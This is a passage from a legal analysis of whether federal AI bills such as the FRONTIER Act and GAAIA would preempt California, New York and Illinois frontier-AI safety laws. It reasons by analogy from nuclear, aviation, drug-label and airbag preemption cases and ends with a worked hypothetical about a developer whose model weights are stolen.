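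The next year, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court ruled 5–4 that federal law did not bar a jury from awarding punitive damages against a nuclear company under state law, even though a state regulator could not have punished the company for unsafe conduct. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plutonium plant in Oklahoma, was contaminated in 1974 and died in a car crash days later. Her father sued the company, and a jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages. Such an award closely resembles safety regulation because it punishes unsafe conduct. But Congress had set up an insurance system for nuclear accidents on the assumption that victims could sue under state law, so the Court concluded that Congress was willing to "tolerate whatever tension there was" between exclusive federal control of nuclear safety and state damages awards.

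Whistleblowers can also rely on state law. Vera English, a technician at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, lost her job after she complained about contamination. She missed the deadline for a federal retaliation claim, so she sued under state law for emotional distress. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Court unanimously let her proceed. Such suits might make a plant run more safely, but the Court found that their effect on the company's radiation decisions was not direct and substantial enough for federal law to preempt them.

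*Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) concerned where the federal field ends. Virginia banned uranium mining, which kept a company from digging up the largest known deposit in the country. Federal regulators control the later milling of the ore and storage of the radioactive waste, but not mining on private land. The company argued that federal law preempted the ban because Virginia's real motive was fear of the milling and the waste. The Court upheld the ban 6–3, with no majority opinion. Justice Gorsuch, writing for three justices, refused to examine the legislature's motives. Justice Ginsburg and two others thought it was enough that Virginia had regulated an activity that Congress left to the states. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, would not have let a state regulate a federal subject indirectly by banning the step before it.

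### Aviation and drones

Federal law governs pilots, aircraft and airspace in detail, but appeals courts disagree about how much of aviation safety it bars states from regulating. In *Abdullah v. American Airlines* (1999), a case about passengers hurt in turbulence, the Third Circuit held that federal law sets the whole standard of care for air safety, though victims can still recover damages under state law. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), the same court held that the preempted field does not include aircraft design.

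The Ninth Circuit looks at how thoroughly federal rules cover the particular subject of a claim. In *Montalvo v. Spirit Airlines* (2007), passengers said airlines should have warned them about blood clots on long flights. Federal rules already prescribed the safety warnings that passengers receive, so the court held that states could not require another. Two years later, *Martin v. Midwest Express* involved a pregnant passenger who fell from an airplane's stairs. Federal rules said almost nothing about stairs, so the court let her sue under state law.

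The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also regulates drones, but courts have not treated drone regulation as an exclusively federal field. Newton, Massachusetts, required owners to register drones with the city and banned flights below 400 feet over private land without the landowner's permission. Michael Singer, a licensed drone pilot, sued. In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), a federal trial judge rejected his argument that federal law occupied the whole field, because the FAA had anticipated some state and local regulation. Singer still won because the FAA generally keeps small drones below 400 feet, so the city had banned most of the flights that federal law allowed. In *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2023), the Fifth Circuit also found that federal law did not occupy the field, and it upheld Texas's limits on flying drones over sites such as refineries and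 stadiums.

The Ninth Circuit's approach would divide AI safety into smaller subjects. If the FRONTIER Act became law, a California rule requiring extra public warnings about a model's dangers would resemble the one in *Montalvo*, because the federal act would regulate disclosure closely. A rule requiring developers to encrypt their model weights would be closer to *Martin*, because the bill, as published by the House, requires large developers to describe how they secure their weights but doesn't set a required level of security.

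### The export controls of June 2026

The June 12 order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 was an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department, a notice that a specific company needs an export license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter also covered the company's Mythos model and applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it could not block foreign users alone on short notice.

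The government was worried about a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

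Commerce had two legal grounds. One was its power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that covers exports at risk of reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers the use of both novel. Commerce had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology, and three of its advisory opinions had said that remote use of software is not an export. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes such letters as common for semiconductor sales to China but the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

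On June 26 Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restrictions, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued to have the letter set aside. It dropped the case once access returned, according to a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so no court decided whether Commerce had the power it claimed.

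The episode is weak evidence that federal law occupies the field today. Commerce restricted who could use two models, for less than three weeks, and set no safety rules for developers. None of the three state laws regulates exports. The 2018 act expressly preempts state law on one subject, participation in foreign boycotts, which suggests that Congress did not mean the act to displace state law on every technology that Commerce might control. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the federal role in evaluating models before release as "still up in the air", which is hard to reconcile with a complete system of regulation.

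### Whether the FRONTIER Act would fill the field

A developer would have a better argument if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act. It could reason as follows:

1. The act would regulate catastrophic risk at every stage. It would require safety frameworks, audits, incident reports and, for the largest companies, licensed assessors, and Commerce could suspend a model in an emergency. A large developer could not even develop a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file in Washington.
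2. Congress would have marked the edge of the field. The Under Secretary would have to set the act's thresholds so that they cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the others.
3. The dangers are national. A biological weapon or a cyberattack would not stop at a state line, and the June letter shows that the federal government treats dangerous models as a security matter.
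4. States may therefore add nothing on catastrophic risk, including measures that the express ban does not mention.

The weakest step is the claim that the act would regulate every stage. To file a disclosure statement, a company gives its name, addresses, owners and contacts, and pays a fee. Federal regulators must examine a nuclear plant's safety before licensing it, but no federal official would have to approve a frontier model before its release. Independent assessors would judge whether safeguards were adequate, but only at the largest developers. A September draft in the Senate came closer to a full system. It combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), though it would also have expressly overridden state AI laws.

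The thresholds give the developer a better argument. If the Under Secretary had found that a smaller company posed no catastrophic risk, a state rule guarding against that risk would contradict a federal judgment. But that conflict would be limited to particular companies and would not show that Congress had barred states from regulating companies above the threshold.

The national-security argument is stronger for AI than it would be for blood plasma. Bullock argues that only the federal government can realistically be trusted with complex, high-stakes national-security projects, and that it has far more regulatory capacity than any state. But he concludes that Congress should build up that capacity, and he still wants preemption to be narrow. Congress has also shared security regulation with the states before. Under a federal program to protect chemical plants from terrorists, which lapsed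 in 2023, states could impose stricter security rules unless they actually conflicted with the federal ones.

States' best argument against field preemption is the bill's text. Section 9 lists three covered subjects, and under *Myrick* the list implies that Congress did not mean to preempt others. The bill also gives state officials a role. A state attorney general who opts in to the federal incident reports could also sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation per day, after notifying the U.S. Attorney General where feasible. If the federal government then sued over the same violations, the state's case would pause. When an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer would have to report it to a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction, which could be the local police.

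A developer could reply that attorneys general would be enforcing federal law, and that Congress ruled out a larger role for them by defining this one. That reply has some merit, but Congress also let attorneys general enforce the children's privacy act, and in *Jones v. Google* state law survived alongside it. Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, calls the bill "targeted" in a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, though he also praises its uniform standards. A court would probably find that the act does not occupy the field, because its wording suggests a limited federal takeover of disclosure, auditing and reporting.

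If a court did find the field of catastrophic AI risk occupied, the nuclear cases suggest that some state law would still survive:

| State measure | Closest nuclear case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| An order to halt a model because it is dangerous | *Pacific Gas*: a moratorium based on safety | Preempted |
| A minimum level of security for model weights | *Pacific Gas*, if the purpose is to prevent a catastrophe | Preempted |
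| A limit on a data center's electricity use to keep prices down | *Pacific Gas*: California's economic purpose | Survives |
| Protection for an engineer who reports a danger | *English* | Survives |
| Damages for people injured by a model | *Silkwood* | Probably survives |

California could not save SB 53 by calling it an economic measure, because SB 53 defines its main duties in terms of catastrophic risk. Injured people would have a stronger argument that their state-law claims survive. The FRONTIER Act would give immunity to licensed assessors but not to developers, which suggests that Congress expected developers to face lawsuits under state law, much as it did with nuclear plants.

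Congress could settle the matter by expressly closing a field to state law. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) treats the failed 2025 moratorium as an attempt to do this, since it would have barred state AI laws whether or not they conflicted with federal law.

### Foreign affairs

The federal-interest argument goes furthest in foreign affairs, where the President's constitutional powers can displace state law without a statute. In 1999 California required insurers doing business in the state to disclose the policies they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their families could find unpaid claims. President Clinton meanwhile negotiated an agreement for Germany and its companies to pay victims through a foundation. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down California's law 5–4.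 The agreement had no preemption clause, but the Court found that California was using threats on an issue the President had chosen to negotiate. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, pointed out that no agreement dealt with disclosure.

An AI developer would want to cite *Garamendi* because the state law preempted there was a disclosure duty. But that law required disclosure from insurers and concerned wartime wrongs in Europe, while SB 53 concerns what American companies tell Americans about present dangers. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court also described cases such as *Garamendi* as involving a narrow set of executive agreements that settle claims against foreign governments or foreign citizens.

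If the United States signed a treaty with China to keep certain tests for biological weapons capabilities secret, and the Senate approved it, a state could not make developers publish those tests. SB 53 would probably not conflict with such a treaty, because it lets developers redact what they publish to protect national security or comply with federal law.

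## Whether the two laws conflict

A single federal rule can preempt a state AI duty even if the express ban does not cover the duty and federal law does not occupy the field. This happens when obeying both is impossible or when the state duty is an obstacle to the federal purpose. The Supreme Court developed much of the modern law on impossibility in cases about drug labels, and much of the law on obstacles in cases about airbags and seat belts.

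### Drug labels and impossibility

In April 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant injected her directly with Phenergan, an antinausea drug made by Wyeth. The drug got into an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her right hand and then her forearm. An intravenous drip would have avoided nearly all the risk. Wyeth's label, which the FDA had approved, warned of gangrene but not specifically about direct injection, and a jury awarded Levine $7.4 million.

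In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the drugmaker Wyeth argued that it could not give the warning Vermont law required without breaking federal law, because it needed the FDA's approval to change the label. Six U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected that defense. An FDA regulation let a brand-name manufacturer strengthen a warning as soon as it applied for approval, without waiting for an answer. The change had to rest on new information, which could include a new analysis of old reports, and Levine had evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations.

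The FDA could have rejected the stronger warning afterward. Wyeth could therefore have defeated the state claim with "clear evidence" that the agency would have done so, but it had none. The lower courts had found that the FDA gave little attention to the choice between injection and drip. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Court explained that a company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA answered that it would not approve the change.

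Generic manufacturers do not have the freedom that Wyeth had. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe neurological disorder, after taking generic metoclopramide, a digestive drug, for several years. Studies had found the disorder in up to 29 percent of patients who took the drug that long. But a generic drug must carry the same label as the brand-name original, and the FDA told the Court that generic manufacturers could not strengthen a warning on their own. At most, they could ask the agency to help persuade the brand-name company to change its label.

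In *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011), the Court held 5–4 that federal law preempted the women's claims. Justice Thomas wrote that the question is whether a company could "independently" do what state law requires. It cannot if it needs permission that an agency may refuse. Otherwise state and federal law would almost never conflict, because a company could always ask the agency to rewrite its rules or Congress to change the statute. The result was hard on the two patients, who could have sued as Levine did if their pharmacists had not substituted the generic for the brand-name drug their doctors prescribed.

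Karen Bartlett took a generic painkiller, sulindac, and suffered a rare reaction that destroyed most of her skin. A New Hampshire jury awarded her $21 million after finding the drug unreasonably dangerous. Federal law barred the manufacturer, Mutual, from changing the drug's composition or its label. According to SCOTUSblog's *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett*, the federal appeals court thought Mutual could still have obeyed both laws by no longer selling sulindac in New Hampshire or by compensating the few patients it harmed.

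The Supreme Court reversed, again 5–4, in *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* (2013). Justice Alito wrote that the Court had always presumed a company does not have to "cease acting altogether" to satisfy both laws. A company can nearly always leave the market, so the appeals court's reasoning would have made impossibility "a dead letter". Bexis (2013), who blogs for lawyers defending drug and device companies, remembered the same argument from the airbag cases and welcomed its rejection. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor called the extension of *Mensing* unnecessary and unwise. She argued that New Hampshire had not ordered Mutual to change anything, and that the company could have sold the drug and paid for the injuries.

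*Bartlett* would protect an AI developer that could not obey both federal and state law. Suppose a federal privacy rule required chatbot companies to delete certain conversations within a day, and a state required them to keep those conversations for a month in case of an incident. The state could not defend its rule by arguing that a company could comply with both laws if it stopped offering its chatbot.

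### Two reporting deadlines and a secret test result

Different deadlines rarely make it impossible to comply with both laws. If a developer learns on March 1 that it lost control of a model and that someone died as a result, it can file the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour report by March 4 and California's 15-day report by March 16. Conflict preemption therefore would not displace California's rule, though the express ban might.

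An obstacle argument based on secrecy would also be weak. The U.S. House text requires the Under Secretary to limit access to the federal reports to staff who need them. That requirement restricts the federal office, not the developer, and the bill lets state attorneys general opt in to receive the same reports.

A state rule is more likely to be preempted if it polices the reports developers file with the federal government. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients hurt by bone screws sued a consultant, alleging that it had lied to the FDA to get the screws cleared. The Court held that federal law preempted the claims. It reasoned that the FDA has its own powers to punish fraud and must decide how hard to use them, and that fear of state juries might lead companies to send the agency far more information than it wants. A developer fined by a state for lying to Commerce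 would make the same argument.

*Buckman* also makes it riskier for a state to fine developers that fail to file the federal report, even though *Bates*, the peanut farmers' case, lets states punish violations of federal labeling rules. An attorney general would be safer opting in and suing for the federal penalty, as the bill expressly allows.

A developer cannot obey both laws if a state requires it to publish information that federal law keeps secret. Suppose a developer and the Energy Department test whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, and the results contain information that the Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to disclose. If a state orders the developer to publish all its test results, that duty would be preempted for the secret passages, but the developer would still have to publish the rest. SB 53 avoids this conflict with an exception for federal law, but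 another state's law might not include one.

Not every federal limit on publication is a flat ban, and the drug cases suggest that small differences in the federal rule would change the result:

| Federal rule on the test result | Closest drug case | Could a state require publication? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must keep it secret | *Bartlett* | No |
| The developer may publish it only if Commerce agrees first | *Mensing* | No |
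| The developer may publish it at once, but Commerce may object later | *Wyeth* | Yes, unless clear evidence shows that Commerce would have objected |
| The developer may choose to redact it | None, because no federal rule forbids publication | Yes, unless the state duty is an obstacle |

The FRONTIER Act takes the last approach. A developer may redact its publications to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but the Act doesn't require it to. If a state demanded the full text, the developer could comply with both laws, so to show a conflict it would have to argue that the state's demand defeats the purpose of letting developers redact. That argument would be good for a passage explaining how to get around a safeguard, because publishing it would cause the harm that redaction is meant to prevent, but weaker for a test score that would only embarrass the developer.

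### Airbags, seat belts and the federal purpose

The law of obstacle preemption took its modern form in a dispute over airbags. In 1984 the Department of Transportation required carmakers to begin fitting "passive restraints", which protect people who do not buckle up. The rule first applied to 10 percent of each company's new cars and let the company choose among airbags, automatic belts and other devices. Alexis Geier was injured while driving a 1987 Honda Accord that had no passive restraints. She sued, arguing that Honda should have installed an airbag.

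Honda could have obeyed both laws by installing airbags in every car. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court nevertheless held 5–4 that the federal standard preempted her claim. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on the department's view that the standard was not a minimum but a way to give manufacturers a range of choices, introduced gradually. The department had several reasons for wanting variety:

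- **Public acceptance.** In the 1970s it had allowed devices that kept a car from starting until the driver buckled up. People disliked them so much that Congress stepped in, and the department feared a similar backlash against airbags.
- **Safety.** Airbags could injure people sitting out of position, especially children.
- **Cost over time.** Owners might not pay to replace an airbag after a crash, which would leave them with no passive protection.
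- **Innovation.** A mix of devices would show which worked best and might lead to cheaper, safer ones.

A jury verdict that every car needed an airbag would have ended that experiment. The federal government also told the Court that such suits would interfere with its plan.

Lower courts then began to treat any choice a federal standard gave manufacturers as a bar to state claims. In 2002 another vehicle hit the Williamson family's 1993 Mazda minivan head on. Thanh Williamson, in a rear aisle seat with only a lap belt, died. Delbert and Alexa Williamson wore lap-and-shoulder belts and survived. The 1989 version of the same federal standard let Mazda use either kind of belt in that seat, and California's courts dismissed the family's suit because it would have taken away that choice.

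In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously revived the suit. Justice Breyer, who had also written *Geier*, reviewed the department's reasons for leaving the choice open. This time the department did not fear a backlash or want a mix of devices, and it did not doubt that the shoulder belt was safer. It was somewhat concerned that a belt across the aisle would get in passengers' way, but it encouraged manufacturers to solve that problem. Mainly, it thought the shoulder belt was not worth the cost in those seats, and the cost was falling.

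Breyer concluded that a cost judgment of that kind does not preempt state law. Most federal safety rules involve one, so if it were enough for preemption, nearly every federal standard would become a maximum. Justice Sotomayor put the test more sharply in a separate opinion, writing that to find preemption, a court needs evidence that the agency had a goal it could reach only if manufacturers kept their choice.

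### Whether judges should look for purposes at all

Justice Thomas agreed that Levine and the Williamsons should win, but he rejected the Court's method. He reasoned that the Supremacy Clause makes only federal "Laws" supreme. A law has to pass both houses of Congress and go to the President, and a regulation has to rest on such a law. Lawmakers' and regulators' hopes go through no such process, so he thinks they cannot displace state law. He traces the mistake to *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), in which the Court struck down Pennsylvania's registration law for immigrants after considering public opinion and bills that Congress had failed to pass.

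The car cases, Geier v. American Honda and Williamson v. Mazda, gave Justice Thomas his best example. Both involved the same federal standard, and in both it gave manufacturers a choice that the state suit would have removed, yet the Court reached opposite results. Thomas saw nothing in the text of the regulation that explained why. He wrote that the only difference was the majority's "psychoanalysis" of the regulators.

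Breyer replied in *Geier* that the U.S. Supreme Court had never treated frustrating a federal objective as a lesser kind of conflict than making compliance impossible. A state rule that everyone can obey may still undermine a federal program that depends on gradual change. The Court also declined to require agencies to state formally that they intend to preempt state law. In *Williamson*, the Court limited the test to "significant" objectives and looked for them in the explanation the department had published when it adopted the rule.

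That reply works better for regulations than for statutes. An agency has to give its reasons when it issues a rule, so a judge can read them. The 535 members of Congress may vote for a bill for many different reasons. A developer arguing that a state safety law frustrated the FRONTIER Act's goal of uniformity would have to rely partly on sponsors' statements, such as the press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, and Thomas would give those no weight.

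Thomas's approach would not always favor the states. In *Wyeth* he suggested that impossibility may be too narrow a test. If federal law gives someone a right to do what a state forbids, the two laws contradict each other, even though the person could obey both by not doing it. He would require the right to appear in the federal text. In *Kansas v. Garcia*, Justice Gorsuch joined Thomas in calling for the Court to stop basing preemption on the purposes of federal law. The Court has not done so, and *Geier* is still good law, but a developer that relies on it would face at least two skeptical justices.

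### A state order to halt a model

Suppose California authorized its attorney general to halt any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and the attorney general used that power against a model the federal government had assessed and left available. The FRONTIER Act's express ban would not cover the order, so the developer would have to show that the order conflicts with federal law, and it would look first at section 8.

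The Secretary of Commerce's power under that section extends to a model's development and internal use as well as its release, and an "imminent" catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending". The procedure has four main steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too close for that. The order lasts at most 45 days.
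2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding on current facts.
4. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the conditions stated in it, or once the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk.

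Only the federal courts in Washington, D.C., could review an order. A developer that violated one would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Federal officials could restrict a model because of such a risk only through this procedure. Commerce could not, for example, use an export-control letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this exclusivity clause as a limit on "any federal actor".

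The clause neither bars a state halt order nor protects one, because it covers only the action described in its first paragraph, which only a federal official can take. The next section names the states, so their absence from this one looks deliberate. A developer might argue that the second paragraph reaches states, since it provides that "no other provision of law" authorizes such an action unless that provision expressly refers to section 8, and a California statute is a provision of law. But that paragraph concerns the same federal action. A court would therefore have to ask whether the state order conflicted with what the federal government had done.

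If the federal government had only tested the model under the voluntary arrangement of June 2026, there would be almost nothing for the state order to conflict with. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) explains that the executive order gives the government up to 30 days with certain models before release and expressly rejects mandatory licensing or preclearance. A test that finds nothing alarming is therefore not federal approval of the model. Even a formal federal decision not to act usually leaves states free to act. In *Sprietsma*, the boat propeller case, the Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided not to require them, and the Court held that this did not stop a state from holding a manufacturer liable for leaving one off.

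The developer's position would improve if Commerce had issued an order under section 8, held a hearing and then lifted the order because it found no imminent risk. But the developer still could not show impossibility, because it could obey California by withdrawing the model, and no federal rule would require it to keep the model on the market. *Bartlett* does not change that, since Mutual won because federal law forbade the changes that state law demanded, not because it had a federal right to sell sulindac. Thomas's test would not help the developer either, because lifting an order removes a federal prohibition, and nothing in section 8 turns that into a right to release the model. Thomas made a similar point about Phenergan, whose approval did not entitle Wyeth to sell it forever with the same label.

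Courts have disagreed about state bans on products that a federal agency has approved. In 2014 Massachusetts banned Zohydro, a new opioid painkiller, because it lacked features that make pills harder to abuse. A federal trial judge blocked the ban, reasoning that a state could not override the FDA's decision that the drug was safe and effective. In *GenBioPro v. Raynes* (2025), by contrast, the Fourth Circuit let West Virginia apply its near-total abortion ban to mifepristone, an abortion drug that the FDA had approved and closely regulated. California would do better than Massachusetts did, because the FRONTIER Act creates no federal approval for a state to override.

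Much would depend on why California issued the order. If the attorney general claimed that the danger was imminent and relied on the same evidence the Secretary had just rejected, the order would contradict a federal finding, and a court might well call it an obstacle. An order based on new evidence would not contradict the finding. An order based on a slower danger would not either, because a catastrophe can be likely within two years without being impending.

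California's position would be strongest if the Secretary of Commerce had failed to act on a warning. Under the bill, a licensed assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, and state attorneys general can opt in to receive assessors' reports. An attorney general might therefore have an expert finding of imminent danger that the Secretary had not acted on. A developer would then struggle to argue that the federal government had struck a careful balance.

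### What the federal record would have to contain

A developer that wants to rely on *Geier* needs more than a federal decision that happens to leave its model available. Imagine a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Commerce restricts public access but lets banks, hospitals and software companies keep using it, so that they can repair their systems before criminals get similar tools. California then orders the developer to shut the model down entirely. The state order would be easy to obey, and it would stop the repairs. For a court to hold that it was an obstacle, the federal record would probably have to show the following:

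1. **A decision with legal force.** The FDA's claim in *Wyeth* that its approvals overrode state law appeared in the preamble to a regulation, and the Court gave it no weight. A section 8 order or a regulation would qualify, but a blog post or a private assurance to the company would not.
2. **Attention to the measure that the state chose.** Commerce would have to have considered a complete shutdown and rejected it. In *Wyeth* the agency had barely considered the stronger warning.
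3. **A goal that depends on leaving the model available.** The record would have to explain why security improves if the banks and hospitals keep their access. A finding that a shutdown would cost too much would put the case closer to *Williamson*.
4. **A consistent position.** The FDA had long described state lawsuits as a useful complement to its work before it changed its mind in 2006. The Court distrusted the reversal, partly because the agency had given the states no chance to comment on it.

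Section 8 would not produce such a record automatically. It requires the Secretary to find only whether a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, not to weigh that risk against the model's benefits. The private assessors' balancing test would not supply the record either, because their opinions are not federal decisions. To get the protection of *Geier*, the Secretary would have to explain the benefits of continued access even though the statute does not require it.

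A developer relying on the bill's regulations would face a different difficulty, because the bill directs the Under Secretary to set "minimum requirements" for safety frameworks. The carmakers won in *Geier* because the airbag rule was not a minimum standard. Suppose the Under Secretary let developers choose among several kinds of safeguards against misuse, and a state required one of them. To establish a conflict, the developer would have to show that the choice served a federal purpose. The rule's published explanation might say, for example, that the country was safer if developers used different safeguards, because attackers who learned to defeat one could defeat every model that relied on it. Without such an explanation, the state would be adding to the federal minimum without conflicting with it.

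The short life of the federal order would also weaken the developer's preemption argument. The Department of Transportation had been working on restraints since 1967 when it issued the airbag rule in 1984, and the Court drew on that whole history. A final order under section 8 expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. If Commerce let its order on the software model lapse, California's shutdown would no longer have a federal plan to obstruct.

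## Three state laws tested under four federal positions

Suppose that over the past 36 months an AI developer called Merrow took in $6 billion, $3 billion of it in the last calendar year, and spent $12 billion on AI development. It has offices in California, New York and Illinois, and since April 2029 it has sold a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Merrow is a large developer under all three state laws and GAAIA, and it belongs to the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

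Merrow promises in its published safety framework that two employees will approve any copying of the model's weights. On August 2, 2029, the company drops that rule to save time. Merrow fires a security engineer in its California office, whose job is to protect the weights, after she objects. On October 1 (day 0), thieves copy the weights. Merrow detects the theft within the hour and restores the rule. On day 10, the thieves use the model to break into a hospital's computers, and a patient is seriously hurt. Merrow learns of the injury that day and calls the police.

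Also assume that Congress enacted the federal text in question on July 1, 2027, and that the first licensed assessor opened by mid-2028. Every state and federal duty would apply by October 2029, when GAAIA's three-year bar on state laws would have nine months left.

### What the three states require of Merrow

- All three states require Merrow to publish a safety framework and to follow it. Dropping the two-person rule broke the duty to follow it.
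- All three also require a report with each new model, regular summaries of internal risks, and incident reports.
- Illinois alone requires a yearly outside audit, and New York and Illinois require registration.
- California and Illinois protect whistleblowers. The engineer qualifies because managing the risk of a serious incident was her job. In the New York office she would have had only the state's general whistleblower law.
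- Each attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Later violations can cost $3 million each in New York and Illinois.

### When each report is due

The state laws count stolen weights only if the theft causes death or bodily injury, so their deadlines start on day 10.

The theft itself is a reportable incident under both federal texts. The FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, gives Merrow 72 hours to report from when it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident occurred. GAAIA gives a developer 15 days from discovery, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

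| Report | What starts the clock | Due |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act incident report | The theft, day 0 | Day 3 |
| GAAIA incident report | The theft, day 0 | Day 15 |
| Emergency report, under all three state laws and both federal texts | The danger to patients, day 10 | Day 11 |
| New York and Illinois incident reports | The injury, day 10 | Day 13 |
| California incident report | The injury, day 10 | Day 25 |

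The FRONTIER Act report must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, and state whether it involved internal use of a model. Merrow could amend the report after the hospital attack, but the bill sets no deadline for amendments.

A company in the top tier also has to deal with its independent verification organization (IVO). Suppose Merrow's IVO had found its safeguards adequate but decides on day 5 that they no longer are. The IVO has seven days to report that to Merrow and the Commerce Department. Merrow then has seven days to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO has seven more to judge whether that response is enough. Merrow must file its response and the IVO's opinion with Commerce within 21 days of receiving the report. If the IVO reports on the last day allowed, that filing is due on day 33.

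### The five questions under each position

With no federal statute, every state duty survives because no federal action has the power to preempt it. Under the state laws, Merrow could keep the theft secret for the first ten days.

GAAIA could preempt state law because it regulates private developers. Its express preemption clause covers Merrow's framework, which deals with risk thresholds and release decisions, and those subjects fall outside the exception for use and deployment. Illinois's audit requirement would also be preempted, since much of the auditor's work is checking the framework. Field preemption would add little. The law firm DLA Piper notes that GAAIA's transparency and auditing duties would expire after three years, and Congress is unlikely to have taken over a whole field with temporary rules. The federal and California laws would not conflict either, because Merrow could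 file a federal report by day 15 and a California report by day 25.

GAAIA would suspend the state duties rather than repeal them, so California could presumably enforce SB 53 again from July 2030. Merrow might object that California would have to pass SB 53 again, because GAAIA stops states from "continuing in effect" such a law.

The FRONTIER Act also has the power to preempt state law. Merrow's framework, model report, internal-risk summaries, incident reports and audit all fall within the three subjects of the Act's express preemption clause, so whether they survive depends on whether they are "new" obligations. None of the four exceptions applies, because these duties target AI developers and do not concern minors, government purchasing or other companies' use of the model. The clause's short list of subjects weighs against field preemption, and the reporting deadlines do not conflict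 with federal law.

Even if the act preempted the model report, New York could probably keep part of it. The clause covers disclosures about a model's characteristics only if they relate to catastrophic risk. Merrow might still have to tell New Yorkers which languages its model supports, but not how it tested the model for help with biological weapons.

The November revision is harder to apply. Representative Trahan released a summary on November 19 and said the full bill text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. If the act becomes a federal floor, state duties that match or exceed the federal ones should survive. The incident-reporting duties may not, because all three states cover fewer incidents than the bill does, and California also allows more time. All three reporting duties survive if the final text displaces only state laws that a company cannot obey alongside the federal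 one, as the health-privacy rule mostly does, but all three could fall if it saves only laws stronger than the federal act.

Merrow might have less paperwork than this suggests, because all three states can accept compliance with certain federal rules in place of their own. The FRONTIER Act might qualify in Illinois because its yearly audit is similar enough to the state's. If it does, Illinois's duties could survive preemption without adding to Merrow's work.

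The table shows the results if the court reads the federal clauses functionally, as Bullock expects courts to read GAAIA's. Each disputed result would depend on the words in quotation marks.

| State duty | No federal statute | GAAIA, section 121 | FRONTIER Act as introduced | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Survives | Falls | Disputed: "new" | Survives |
| Follow the framework | Survives | Disputed: "development" | Disputed: "with respect to" | Survives |
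| Model report | Survives | Disputed: "development" | Disputed: "new" | Survives |
| Summaries of internal risks | Survives | Disputed: "deploy" | Disputed: "new" | Survives |
| Incident reports | Survives | Disputed: "development" | Disputed: "new" | Disputed: the final text's wording for a stronger state law |
| Illinois's audit | Survives | Falls | Disputed: "new" | Survives |
| Whistleblower protection | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
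| Registration | Survives | Survives | Disputed: "registration" | Survives |
| State fines | Survives | Survives or falls with each duty | Survives or falls with each duty | Survives or falls with each duty |

The engineer is protected under every position, but she would need California's law most under the FRONTIER Act, which has no whistleblower section. GAAIA would add a federal claim, because its whistleblower section covers reports of violations of federal AI law, which would include failing to follow a framework. The section also covers independent contractors.

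### California's incident report under GAAIA

Merrow's best argument starts with the heading of section 121 in the U.S. House of Representatives draft, "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development". "Federalization" suggests that Congress meant to take over the state laws it was copying. Incident reporting is one of the duties it copied, with the same 15-day deadline as California's. Merrow could add that California's reporting duty applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model, whether or not they have released it, so the law singles out developers because of what they develop.

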